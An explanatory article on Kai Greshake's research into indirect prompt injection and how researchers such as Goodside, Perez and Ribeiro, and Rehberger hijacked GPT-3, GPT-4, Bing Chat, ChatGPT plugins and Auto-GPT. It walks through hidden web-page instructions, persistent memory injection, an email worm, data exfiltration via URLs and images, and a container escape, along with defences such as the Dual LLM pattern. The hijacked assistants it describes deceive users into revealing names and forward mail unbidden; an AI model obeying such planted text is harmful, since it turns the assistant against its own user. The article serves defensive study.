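# Kai Greshake's warnings about language models with tools, plugins and autonomy

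## Chatbots, tools and prompt injection before February 2023

Kai Greshake is a German computer security researcher and the first author of the February 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection. In this attack, an attacker takes control of a chatbot through text it reads while working on a task, such as a web page or an email, without having to talk to the chatbot. From 2023 on, Greshake argued that letting a language model use tools and read strangers' text gives an attacker something close to arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on someone else's machine. He also argued that no reliable fix exists and that companies were deploying these systems faster than they could secure them.

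Greshake came to the subject from ordinary security work. His profile on the freelance marketplace Toptal lists a bachelor's degree in cybersecurity from Saarland University and jobs as a penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. He found a critical flaw in Symantec software that protects industrial plants. When *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the new attack, he was working for sequire technology, an IT company in Saarbrücken, and still listed Saarland University as an affiliation.

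### One stream of text

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that continues whatever text it receives. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the end, and predicts again. A chatbot is an LLM whose input is laid out as a conversation, so that the likely continuation is a helpful reply.

A model's context window is everything it has before it at one moment. In a typical product, that includes the developer's instructions (be polite, answer in French, never discuss competitors), the user's request, and any documents the software has fetched. A person would see three kinds of material, written by people with different rights to give orders, but the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside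 an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiter's system that scores job applications. The recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV go into the same sequence, so the model may follow a line in the CV that reads like an instruction.

Developers can label the parts of a model's input by source. In March 2023 OpenAI published ChatML, a format that marks which text comes from the developer, the user and the model. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* quotes OpenAI's developers as hoping that the labels would help to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". Labels help somewhat, because training can teach a model to give more weight to text labeled as the developer's. But this is only a learned tendency, and no separate software checks each sentence and stops the wrong ones from being treated as orders.

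### A tool call, step by step

On its own, an LLM only produces text. It can't look anything up, and it has no information about events after its training. To get around this, developers connect it to tools, which are functions outside the model that it can call to search the web, send email or run code.

Suppose a user asks an assistant about today's weather in Paris. The application puts a short description of each available tool, including web search, in the context window, followed by the user's question. The model continues this text, probably with a request in a fixed format that names the search tool and gives a query such as "weather Paris today". The model can only write this request and cannot run the search itself.

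The application, which is ordinary software, recognises the format, runs the search and pastes the result into the context window after the existing text. Then it runs the model again on the whole text. Because the text now includes a forecast, the likely continuation is a sentence telling the user that it is 25 degrees in Paris. OpenAI's developer guide uses much the same example and describes the process as a multi-step conversation between the application and the model. The loop can repeat many times, with each result leading to another call.

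Researchers had found more than one way to get models to write such requests. Greshake and his co-authors cite Toolformer, which trains a model to decide which outside service to call, when, and with what inputs. They also cite ReAct, which uses prompting alone to make the model alternate between written reasoning and actions.

Nothing goes wrong in the weather example because the search result contains only weather. But two features of the loop matter for what came later. The application acts on what the model writes, and the search result, which anyone with a website could have written, enters the same stream of text as the developer's instructions. There it can affect what the model writes next, including the next tool call.

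### What the database engineers did about it

Security people already knew this kind of problem. The technology site Hackaday (2022) remarked in its coverage of the first attacks on LLMs that many exploits depend on a system mistaking user-supplied data for instructions. SQL injection is the textbook example.

SQL is the language in which most websites talk to their databases. To look up a visitor, a careless programmer builds a command by gluing strings together, as in an example from the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*:

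`"select * from users where username = '" + username + "'"`

If the visitor types "maria", the database finds Maria. Only the closing quotation mark marks the end of the name, so a visitor who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database runs whatever SQL comes after it as a command. In Willison's example, that command deletes the whole table of users. Other versions let an attacker copy the entire database or, as David C notes, run code on the server that hosts it.

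The cure is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder:

`select * from users where username = ?`

and passes the name separately. The database now has the structure of the command fixed independently of the name, and it handles the name purely as a value to compare. A visitor who types a quotation mark and a deletion command has merely searched for a user with a very strange name. No cleverness in the input changes this, because the engine never reads the input as SQL. Engineers took a long time to adopt the cure everywhere, though. By David C's account researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of break-ins and leaks before better defaults made the flaw rare on websites.

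In September 2022, Willison asked for a way to send GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, instructions and data in separate slots. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted them separately, and that instructions placed in the data slot could still override the original ones. Separating the two in the interface did not make the model treat them as different kinds of text.

SQL has a formal grammar, so a database can distinguish a command from a value by its position. English has no such grammar. In an exchange that Willison (2022) reproduces in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, the software engineer known as Glyph argued that the SQL defences correct a mistake in syntax, whereas a prompt has no syntax to get wrong. People also want the model to take in what a document means. A program that summarises an email has to process the sentence "please send me the figures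 by Friday" as a request, or the summary will be useless. It should then report the request without acting on it, but no grammar marks that difference.

### 2022: the attack gets a name

Preamble, a company in California, seems to have been the first to report the problem. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble's staff wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, got an acknowledgement within half an hour, and sent more examples the next day. They kept their report private until 22 September. Riley Goodside had posted his own examples on Twitter about ten days earlier, and Willison had proposed the name "prompt injection" the day after Goodside's post. In *Trust No AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (2024) divides the credit the same way and names Preamble as the discoverer. Selvi (2022) had already given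 the same order of events in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group.

In his demonstration, Goodside instructed GPT-3 to translate a text from English into French. The text contained an instruction to disregard the translation task and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to his prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must keep translating, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

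Over the following days, people proposed defences and others found ways around them. Goodside suggested putting the input in quotation marks, in a standard data format, but Brian Mastenbrook found an input that got through. Several people suggested having a second model check the first model's output for signs of an attack. Marco Buono responded with an input that also contained a message for the second model, which then reported no problem. Willison, who had at first been amused, was now worried. He wrote that a defence that worked in 99% of cases would not be enough, because someone would eventually find the remaining 1%, and that each new version of a model might undo the protection a developer had worked out for the old one.

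Two papers reported measurements of prompt injection. The earlier one, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), came from staff at Preamble and a researcher at Tufts University. They had several models classify words, then added a sentence demanding the wrong answer. They report success rates of 42.5% on one older model, BERT, and 67.5% on two of its relatives. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because BERT and its relatives fill in blanked-out words and never learned to follow instructions. The added sentence may have worked only by putting the wrong answer nearby. For GPT-3, the paper shows one case, in which the model scored the planted answer nearly 14 percentage points above the true one.

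Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, ran the more telling test two months later. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and attacked each with "goal hijacking", which tries to make the model print a chosen sentence instead of doing its job, and "prompt leaking", which tries to make it reveal the developer's instructions. Against the strongest version of GPT-3 they tested, they hijacked the goal in 58.6% of attempts with their best settings and leaked the prompt in 23.6%. Hijacking worked 70% of the time when the chosen sentence was harmless.

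In their comparison of five models, attacks succeeded in 13.8% of attempts on the smallest version of GPT-3 and 30.5% on the predecessor of the strongest version. The ranking in between is somewhat uneven, and the sample is small. But the direction makes sense, because a model that is better at following instructions will also be better at following an attacker's. If so, nobody could count on ordinary progress in capability to solve the problem.

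### Why it looked harmless, and what changed

Still, it was hard to say whom these attacks harmed. Someone who got GPT-3 to output a rude phrase instead of a translation saw it only on their own screen. A leaked prompt might expose a startup's trade secret. The best-known attack outside a demonstration came on 15 September 2022, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Within hours, strangers embarrassed the company by getting the bot to threaten the president, accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer and recite its own instructions.

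Greshake and his co-authors later described prompt injection in this period as mostly individuals attacking their own copy of a model. *Compromising LLMs* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides for the Black Hat security conference, shows users talking ChatGPT out of its restrictions, followed by the question "but is this a problem?" The next slide turns to models with tools, outside data and the power to act. Willison had already anticipated some of this. He was using GPT-3 to turn plain-English questions into database queries, and his first post warned that untrusted input in such a prompt could have dangerous results.

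OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it soon had more than 100 million users. On 6 February 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2023), announced a rival, Bard, in *An important next step on our AI journey* and opened it to selected testers. A day later Microsoft (2023) launched a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot running on an OpenAI model, and said it would extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. Microsoft hoped to gain ground on Google by being first with conversational search, Bass (2023) reported for Bloomberg. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch that the "race starts today" and "We're going to move fast", according to *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*, which Goldman (2023) co-wrote.

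The new Bing extended the weather example to the whole web, answering questions by reading and summarising online pages. A sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could also read whatever page the user had open. These pages were untrusted data, meaning text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. They now entered the context window of a product for the general public, so an instruction written by one person could harm another.

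The safety passage in Microsoft's announcement covers misinformation, harmful content, discrimination and "data safety", but the announcement does not mention instructions in web pages. OpenAI had received Preamble's report nine months earlier.

Direct prompt injection, the older kind of attack, appeared almost at once. According to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat*, the press was reporting by 10 February that Bing had revealed its confidential instructions. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had used direct prompt injection to obtain them, along with the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney. The attacker was again the user, and the harm was minor embarrassment for Microsoft.

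Greshake was instead thinking about attacks in which the user is the victim. In mid-February he and Christoph Endres, a colleague at sequire, contacted researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, also in Saarbrücken. According to Koltermann (2023), in *Successful cooperation between CISPA researchers and IT company sequire technology*, the two hypothesized that applications with a built-in LLM had a security hole, and the group wrote a first paper within a week.

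## February to May 2023: hidden text that takes control of an assistant

On 23 February, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) posted *More than you've asked for*, which named the attack indirect prompt injection and described what an attacker could do with it. In May the six authors replaced this preprint with a much longer version, *Not what you've signed up for*, which added tests on GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

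Something similar had already happened by accident. A Bing Chat user had criticized the chatbot in an online post. The chatbot later looked this person up on request, read the post and stayed hostile for the rest of the conversation. Greshake and his co-authors wanted to know what an attacker could do on purpose.

They sorted the attacks by how the text reaches the model and what effect it has. An attacker can leave the text where a model is likely to find it, such as a web page, a social media post or a public code library, or send it directly in an email. An attacker can also trick a person into pasting it, which works even on a chatbot with no web access. The May version lists six kinds of harm: stealing information, fraud, spreading malware, taking lasting control of the assistant, distorting what the user reads, and making the assistant useless. The victim might be anyone who asks about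 a certain topic, one chosen person, or an automated system that nobody is watching.

### The mock assistants

In February the authors had no access to Bing Chat, so they built their own assistants by connecting text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, to tools through an open-source library called LangChain. For the May version of the paper, they built another on GPT-4. Depending on the experiment, the assistant could search the web, read the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read and send email, look in the address book, or save notes to a memory.

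All the tools were mock-ups. When the model requested a search, the program returned text that the authors had prepared, and no email left the computer. The authors also set the model to always pick the most likely next token, which makes a run easier to repeat.

The developer's instructions to GPT-4 included a warning to avoid prompt injections, but the published attacks still worked. The program made them easier by passing tool results to the model as system messages, the label normally used for the developer's instructions, so a hostile email looked as if it came from the developer. An application that labels tool results separately might be harder to attack.

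### Getting in, staying in and spreading

In one experiment, a user asks where Albert Einstein was born. The assistant searches and receives a Wikipedia article with an extra comment in the middle, written in the page's source so that a browser would not display it. The comment tells the model to search for a nonsense keyword. That search returns another text from the attacker, which tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the user learns that Einstein was born in Ulm, "me hearties". (The authors used the pirate accent in many of their tests, as a harmless and obvious sign that an attack had worked.)

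The attacker therefore needs room for only a sentence or so on a public page. The text that this sentence makes the assistant fetch can be as long and suspicious-looking as the attacker likes, because the user never sees it. In the GPT-3 version, the hidden comment took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the context window, or 1.8%. Greshake and colleagues cited this figure to answer the objection that a short injection would have no effect in a long page. It shows that a short injection can work, but it comes from a single article and the shortest wording they could get to work.

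Other experiments examined what an attacker could do after compromising a model. In the remote-control experiment, the injected text was disguised as a security feature that required the assistant to check a certain web address for updates before handling each request. When the user asked for a summary of a page about birds, GPT-4 fetched the attacker's page first, found an instruction there, and then summarised the bird page in a pirate accent. The attacker could change the assistant's orders at any time by editing that page. The assistant could also send data to the attacker, because a web address can contain any text, and fetching the address delivers that text to whoever runs the server. GPT-3 had trouble following the injected instructions over several turns. In February the authors predicted that better models would manage it, and GPT-4 did in the run they published in May.

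Starting a new conversation normally removes an injection because it clears the context window. Greshake and his co-authors gave their assistant a memory and had the compromised model save the attacker's instruction there as a note about the last conversation. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall that conversation. It then read the note and started talking like a pirate again.

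The email experiment comes closest to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A user called John asked the assistant to check his mail. One message, from someone called Trucy, contained a party invitation and instructions for any digital assistant that read it, along with a false claim that John had approved them. GPT-4 requested the address book and sent the message on to all three people in it, including John and Trucy. Then it told John that it had followed the instructions in Trucy's email.

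So this worm was hardly stealthy, though the messages had gone out by the time John heard about it. The published run stops there, without a second assistant opening a copy, so it shows a model passing the injection on but not whether the text would survive many rounds of copying.

### Bing Chat

Soon after the preprint came out, the authors got access to Bing Chat, and by 1 March they had a demonstration online. It used the Edge sidebar, which needed the user's permission to read an open page. Greshake put the injection on a web page in text with a font size of zero. The user only had to chat with Bing while the page was open, even if they didn't ask about the page.

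Bing then introduced itself as a pirate standing in for the regular chatbot, which it said was offline, and tried to find out the user's name. Vice's technology section, Motherboard, reported that the researchers also showed Bing asking for an email address and credit card details on the pretext of placing an order. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Willison called this "a really clever attack" and said that letting chatbots read text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble".

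Greshake told Motherboard that the injection was "completely passive" and consisted only of ordinary text that changed Bing's goals "by simply asking it to". The injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. He expected Microsoft would have to make Bing less useful until research could offer stronger guarantees about how such models behave. Otherwise, he said, users would face significant risks to their personal information.

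Microsoft replied that it was "taking appropriate action" and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. It also advised customers to be careful about giving out personal information. Greshake noted on the project page that Microsoft had stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub Pages, the free hosting service that the project page used. The block applied only to those addresses and did not change how Bing Chat handled hidden text on other pages. The May paper includes a successful attack on Bing Chat dated 4 April, run from a page stored on the authors' own computer.

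Hackaday's *ChatGPT, Bing, and the Upcoming Security Apocalypse* (2023) presented the demonstration as less alarming, since the user must already be on a compromised website. This does limit the attack, but less than it seems to. As Greshake had told Motherboard, an attacker doesn't need to control the site, because a comment posted on someone else's page could carry the injection. A better reason for calm was that Bing could do so little. It had no access to the user's mailbox or bank account, so the attacker had to persuade the user to hand something over.

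In February, Greshake and colleagues had limited success using GPT-3 to get a user's name through conversation. It often failed to ask for the name or to send it on, and they had to make it repeat the attacker's command in its own replies to keep the attack going. Bing Chat, running on GPT-4, was rather good at the task and needed much less help. In one session, a tester asked about the next day's weather. Bing answered and asked whether the tester had plans, and the tester mentioned being a journalist. Bing then asked what they wrote about and whether they used a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" online community, with a scrambled version of the name at the end of the address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The injected text had set the goal and told Bing to avoid suspicion, but it suggested no topics or tricks. The researchers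 had in mind a government trying to identify journalists or whistleblowers.

Other injections changed Bing's answers. One made it deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Another made it hide The New York Times as a source, and when the tester asked why, Bing ran searches to support the claim that the newspaper was unreliable. A third gave Bing so many tasks the user couldn't see that it often timed out without answering. Bing's filters gave little protection because they checked what the user typed. When a tester typed in a known trick for getting around the rules, Bing ended the session, but the same kind of text got through when it came from a web page.

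All these tests used local pages in the Edge sidebar. The authors didn't want to plant injections that other people's chatbots might find, so they never tested whether Bing would select a page containing an injection from real search results and follow the instructions. They thought Bing would, and pointed to people who had put instructions for it on their personal pages and seen its answers change. This evidence is anecdotal, though the model would have received the text in much the same way.

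The attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was the weakest. Copilot builds its context window partly from other files the programmer has opened. The authors put an injection in a comment in one file and changed what Copilot suggested in another. The effect shrank considerably inside larger projects. The authors couldn't tell how often the attack would work in practice, because Copilot's rules for selecting snippets from those files are secret. Besides, a programmer who installs a hostile code library has already let its author run code on their machine, though an injection is harder to detect because automated tests ignore comments.

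### "As powerful as arbitrary code execution"

On the page that accompanies the project's code, *New ways of breaking app-integrated LLMs*, Greshake (2023) concludes that prompt injections "can be as powerful as arbitrary code execution". The more cautious claim in the paper is that processing untrusted text is analogous to executing arbitrary code.

The page opens with a quotation from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had been commenting on Bing Chat's odd behaviour. Branwen describes a language model as a machine "running programs written in natural language". In Branwen's view, retrieval, which people think of as giving the model fresh facts, amounts to "downloading random new unsigned blobs of code from the Internet", many of them written by adversaries, and running them with full privileges. Software companies sign their programs cryptographically so that a computer can check who wrote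 them before running them, but the text on a web page has no such signature.

Arbitrary code execution has its own limits. An attacker who gains it through a browser flaw can do whatever the browser is allowed to do, such as read the user's files or use an open banking session, but does not automatically become the computer's administrator. A fair comparison therefore has to consider what a hijacked assistant is allowed to do.

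To attack an assistant that can read email, read contacts and send email, like the one in the worm experiment, an attacker only needs to know the victim's address. The next time the victim asks for a summary of new mail, the attacker's message enters the context window, and if the model follows it, the attacker can use all three tools. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common security flaws, describes how an attacker could have the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Since many websites reset passwords by email, the attacker could also request a reset and have the assistant forward the link, or write to all the victim's contacts from the victim's own address. Greshake's claim is about right for this mailbox, because someone running malicious code inside the victim's mail program could do much the same.

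Now take the tools away one at a time:

- **Without contacts**, the attacker loses a convenient list of names but little else. Theft works as before, because the hostile email can include the address to send things to. Even the worm can continue, more slowly, by replying to people whose messages are in the inbox.
- **Without sending**, the worm stops and the assistant can no longer mail anything out. The attacker can still distort the summary, hide a message or show the victim a harmful link. If the link's address contains private data, one click sends it out, as in the journalist test. And if the assistant can fetch web pages, it may not even need the click, so an assistant that only reads is not necessarily safe.
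- **Without reading email**, the attacker has lost the way in. The assistant can still send messages to the user's contacts, but a stranger's email never reaches the model. It also can't do most of what people want an email assistant for.

OWASP recommends giving an assistant that only summarises mail read-only access, or requiring the user to review each message and press "send". With that review, John would have seen the three odd party invitations in the worm experiment before they went out. Approval helps as long as people read what they approve, but Greshake and colleagues doubted that users would watch every step an assistant takes.

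An attacker can therefore gain at most the sum of the assistant's permissions, and the combination matters more than any single tool. If the assistant has only three email tools, the attacker can't open the victim's photos or switch on the camera, because no tool does either. Ordinary malicious code might look for another flaw in the operating system to gain more privileges, but this assistant has no way to do that. If a developer adds a tool that runs programs, controlling the assistant becomes almost literally code execution.

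The other difference is reliability. A computer program generally does what its instructions specify, while a model may ignore an injection, stop following it halfway or get a step wrong. Greshake and colleagues accepted that the attacks are "probabilistic in nature" and that some might succeed only rarely, but argued that the damage from a success justified concern. Long attacks are the least reliable because every step has to work. If each of four steps works nine times in ten, the whole attack works about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

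But attackers can try many times, so they may tolerate a failure rate that would make ordinary software useless. If an injection works on only 1% of attempts, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Identical emails to identical assistants would not be independent, though an attacker can vary the wording. A worm can also grow at modest success rates. If each victim has 200 contacts, 5% of them use a similar assistant and one message in five works, every infected assistant infects two more on average. These numbers are only illustrations.

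The paper gives examples of successful attacks but no success rates, because failures weren't counted. Greshake and his co-authors explain that success is hard to define in a conversation that depends on what the user says next. They report that their injections often worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks took. They had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot, the products closest to their mock assistants. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to hijack a simulated email assistant, later made success countable by scoring an attack as successful only if the model made a tool call that the user had not authorised.

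## March 2023 to 2024: plugins, Auto-GPT and the claim that no fix is possible

On 23 March 2023, a month after the first preprint on indirect prompt injection, OpenAI began letting some users connect ChatGPT to other companies' services through add-on tools called plugins. Its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, listed twelve partners, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. OpenAI also ran two plugins of its own, a web browser and a code interpreter that executes programs the model writes.

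Users picked their plugins at the start of a conversation. ChatGPT then received the developer's description of each plugin and chose when to call it. One conversation could therefore include a plugin that read strangers' web pages and another that could open the user's mailbox.

OpenAI's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could perform "sophisticated prompt injection" and send fraudulent emails. So OpenAI limited its browser to fetching pages and did not let it submit forms, but acknowledged that some risk remained. The mock assistants in Greshake's experiments had been able to send data out just by fetching a page.

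OpenAI also published a retrieval plugin, which searched a user's own files, notes and emails. OpenAI considered privacy the main risk because the plugin had no effects outside the chat. But an email archive contains text written by other people, and Greshake and colleagues warned that attackers could plant injections in the documents such a plugin searches.

On the project page, Greshake wrote that the group expected its attacks to work on plugins too, and called prompt injection "a significant roadblock to the deployment of LLMs". He also worried about automated systems at large technology companies and in government surveillance, where a model might process incoming messages with nobody watching. In the paper, he and his co-authors described LLMs as "vulnerable gatekeepers" to other software and expected more autonomy to increase the danger.

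Auto-GPT, an open-source program released at the end of March, provided that autonomy. The user gave it a goal, and GPT-4 split it into steps, chose a tool, read the result and wrote its own next prompt. This made Auto-GPT an agent, meaning an LLM that makes a series of tool calls with little or no human approval. In *Prompt injection*, Willison wrote that systems like Auto-GPT and plugins turned the attack "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

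Other security professionals disagreed about how serious the risk was. In VentureBeat's *How prompt injection can hijack autonomous AI agents like Auto-GPT*, Dan Shiebler of Abnormal Security imagined a detective agency that uses Auto-GPT to research people online. Someone under investigation could put up a web page containing instructions for the program to email them the agency's database. Shiebler thought such risks would put many companies off. Joseph Thacker of AppOmni told VentureBeat that the attacks were "worth talking about" but would not be catastrophic.

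In June, researchers at the security firm Positive Security had Auto-GPT summarise a web page they controlled, and a prompt injection in the page made it execute arbitrary code. By default, the user had to approve each command. *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes how an attacker could get that approval by injecting coloured messages into the user's console or by exploiting Auto-GPT's unreliable statements about what it planned to do. On some installations, the code could also escape the container meant to isolate it from the rest of the computer.

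### Rehberger's plugin attack

Greshake's group had no access to ChatGPT's plugins, so others had to test the prediction. Johann Rehberger first noticed that a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin, although the user had only asked it to read the page. In May he tried something more serious, which he describes in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace The Red. He used WebPilot, a plugin that reads web pages, together with Zapier, which can read a user's email once the user has granted it access. The attack had four steps:

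1. The user asked ChatGPT to visit a page, and WebPilot returned its text, including Rehberger's instructions.
2. ChatGPT called Zapier, fetched the user's latest email and summarised it in 20 words.
3. It added the summary to the end of a web address on a server that the attacker controlled.
4. It called WebPilot again to open that address, which delivered the summary to the attacker.

Security engineers call a program in ChatGPT's position a confused deputy. It has authority that the attacker lacks, and the attacker tricks it into using that authority. Neither plugin had malfunctioned. WebPilot had opened two pages on request, and Zapier had read an email for a user who had given it permission. Rehberger therefore wanted ChatGPT itself changed so that, by default, one plugin's output could not trigger another plugin.

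Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm such actions. Rehberger stressed that the confirmation had to be authenticated, because otherwise an attacker could tell ChatGPT to open the confirmation link. In June, OpenAI recommended a similar step to developers building their own tools. According to Willison, it told them to have applications ask users before sending an email or making a purchase, and to take information only from "trusted tools". The second recommendation is hard to follow when building an assistant that reads email or the web.

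The demonstration shows that the attack could work, but not how often. ChatGPT sometimes asked for permission, so Rehberger had included a line discouraging it from doing so. A Tom's Hardware reporter estimated in *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* that the bot might follow an injected instruction half the time or less.

### The Black Hat talk

In August 2023, Greshake and his five co-authors presented their findings at the Black Hat conference. Their slides included Rehberger's work and a way to steal data without the user clicking anything. Many chatbots display an image when the model writes the image's web address in a certain format. If an injection makes the model put private data in that address, the user's browser sends the data to the attacker when it tries to load the image. Roman Samoilenko had described this trick against ChatGPT in April.

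Under "Future Attacks", Greshake and colleagues listed AI worms and botnets. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that take orders from one attacker. The botnet idea extended their remote-control experiment, since many assistants could check the same page for orders. The evidence for both forecasts still came from mock-ups, and the authors put a question mark after "LLM Botnets".

Another slide, headed "Military Usage", had only a link to Donovan, a product Scale AI was selling for defence work. The slides give no argument, but an attack through documents would matter there because intelligence analysts spend much of their time reading text written by adversaries. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, has since planned to connect Grok and other models to every classified and unclassified network in his department, according to The Stack's *Pentagon to plug Grok into classified networks*.

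The speakers named five possible defences: "begging", retraining, segmenting, a supervisor LLM, and sandboxing and securing the tools. Begging presumably means instructing the model to ignore injections, which the authors had tried without success in their GPT-4 assistant. Segmenting would mean marking where instructions end and data begins. A supervisor is a second model that monitors the first. The first four defences are meant to prevent an attacker from taking over the model, while sandboxing limits what the model can do if that happens.

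On the closing slide, Greshake and colleagues called LLMs "inherently unsafe" and wrote that "there is no mitigation, and there can be no mitigation." Taken literally, this can't be right, because in computer security a mitigation is anything that reduces a risk, and sandboxing does that. They probably meant that nobody could make the model itself reliably resist injections.

### The case against a fix

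The same six people had been more careful in their paper three months earlier. They wrote that it was "currently hard to imagine a foolproof solution" and called for more research on how attacks and defences would work in practice. They gave their reasons for pessimism in their discussion of defences.

They first considered training. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with human feedback to refuse harmful requests, which made some attacks harder. But people kept finding new ones, and they compared fixing each as it appeared to a game of "Whack-A-Mole". They also cited a theoretical result that training of this kind cannot prevent every undesired behaviour. That result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how hard the remaining attacks are to find, which a developer would also want to know.

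A filter could remove hidden instructions before the model reads the text, but it would have to recognise them first. If the filter is itself a capable model trained to follow instructions, the hostile text may hijack it as well. A simpler model that was never trained to follow instructions might be immune, but it could miss instructions written in code.

The authors converted an injection into Base64, a standard encoding that looks like a random string of letters and digits, and put it on a page open in Bing Chat's sidebar. Bing decoded the string and followed the instructions. The authors had to include a short request in plain English to decode the string, and a simple filter could have caught that request. They expected that future models might decode such text without being asked.

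A supervisor could avoid the hostile text by looking only at the assistant's answer. This might catch a scam, which is often recognisable whatever the source said. A false summary is harder to catch, because the supervisor has to read the original page to check it, and the injection can then reach the supervisor too. The authors thought it more promising to look inside the model for unusual patterns in how it arrives at its predictions, but nobody had shown that this would work against an attacker trying to avoid detection.

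This is a good argument against relying on any of these defences, but it doesn't prove that no defence can exist. Its weakest step is the assumption that a model able to understand an instruction can always be made to obey it. People often read instructions without following them, and the paper doesn't show that a model couldn't learn to do the same, though in 2023 nobody knew how to train one to do it reliably. Having to fool two different models may also make an attacker fail more often, even if neither model is safe on its own. So the evidence supported the paper's wording better than the slide's.

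### ChatML and the two-model design

OpenAI's developers had been more optimistic and hoped that the labels in ChatML would eventually solve injections. They reasoned that the labels would let the model tell whether an instruction came from the developer, the user or the model itself, according to the copy of the ChatML document that edwardzjl (2023) posted as *openai's chat markup language*.

ChatML did help with one problem, forged developer messages. If an application puts everything into a single string, a user can forge such a message by typing the marker that begins it. OpenAI compared this to SQL injection, and the solution is similar, since ChatML can pass the markers separately from the text. But an attacker doesn't need to forge a label if the model will follow an instruction under the wrong one. ChatML's first version also had no separate label for web pages or emails, the material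 that carries indirect injections. And OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that it had trained its models on few developer messages and that they responded much more strongly to examples in users' messages.

Greshake pointed out that the group's attacks worked on GPT-4 with ChatML. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the format had already solved the problem, but weaker evidence about what labels could eventually do, because the mock assistant put tool results under the developer's label.

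By May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was expressing doubts similar to Greshake's. In remarks that Willison reproduced, Altman said that stopping prompt injection every time would need "a whole new paradigm" and that LLMs might never be suitable for certain purposes. He said OpenAI was working on new approaches, but its training materials still recommended putting delimiters, such as quotation marks, around untrusted text. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, called this ineffective.

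Willison (2023) had already tried to design an assistant that would be safe even if its model could not be made safe. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* proposed a "privileged" model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a "quarantined" model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the email under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1` without receiving the email's text. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and notifies the privileged model that it is ready. The privileged model then sends a command to display `$VAR2` to the user. An injection in the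 email can distort the summary, but it never reaches the model that can send or delete messages.

An assistant built this way can't read a colleague's email and decide what to do about it, because the model that decides isn't allowed to see the email. Willison allowed an exception for answers that software can check, such as one category from a fixed list. The quarantined model could also still persuade the user to copy private data and paste it into an attacker's website, and one programming mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", but he explains that CaMeL, a later Google DeepMind system, built on it and addressed a flaw in it.

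So a system may still be fixable even if its model isn't, because engineers can treat the model as a component that an attacker may control and restrict what it can reach. In 2025, eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere proposed several such designs, which Willison (2025) reviewed in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

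The Black Hat speakers accepted this as well. After ruling out any mitigation, Greshake and colleagues advised developers to use "extreme caution", which would make LLMs less useful, and warned that recovering that usefulness would take substantial investment. They and Willison therefore largely agreed on the engineering. None of them knew how to secure the general-purpose assistant that companies were advertising, which reads anything and acts on it.

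### Early tests of the warning

Government agencies took the problem seriously quite early. In July 2023 the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, published a notice describing indirect prompt injection as an intrinsic vulnerability of language models built into applications. Greshake's group had informed the BSI after the group's attacks worked on Bing, so the notice shows that the agency accepted the argument but is not independent evidence for it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued its own warning later that summer, as Popular Science reported in *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack*.

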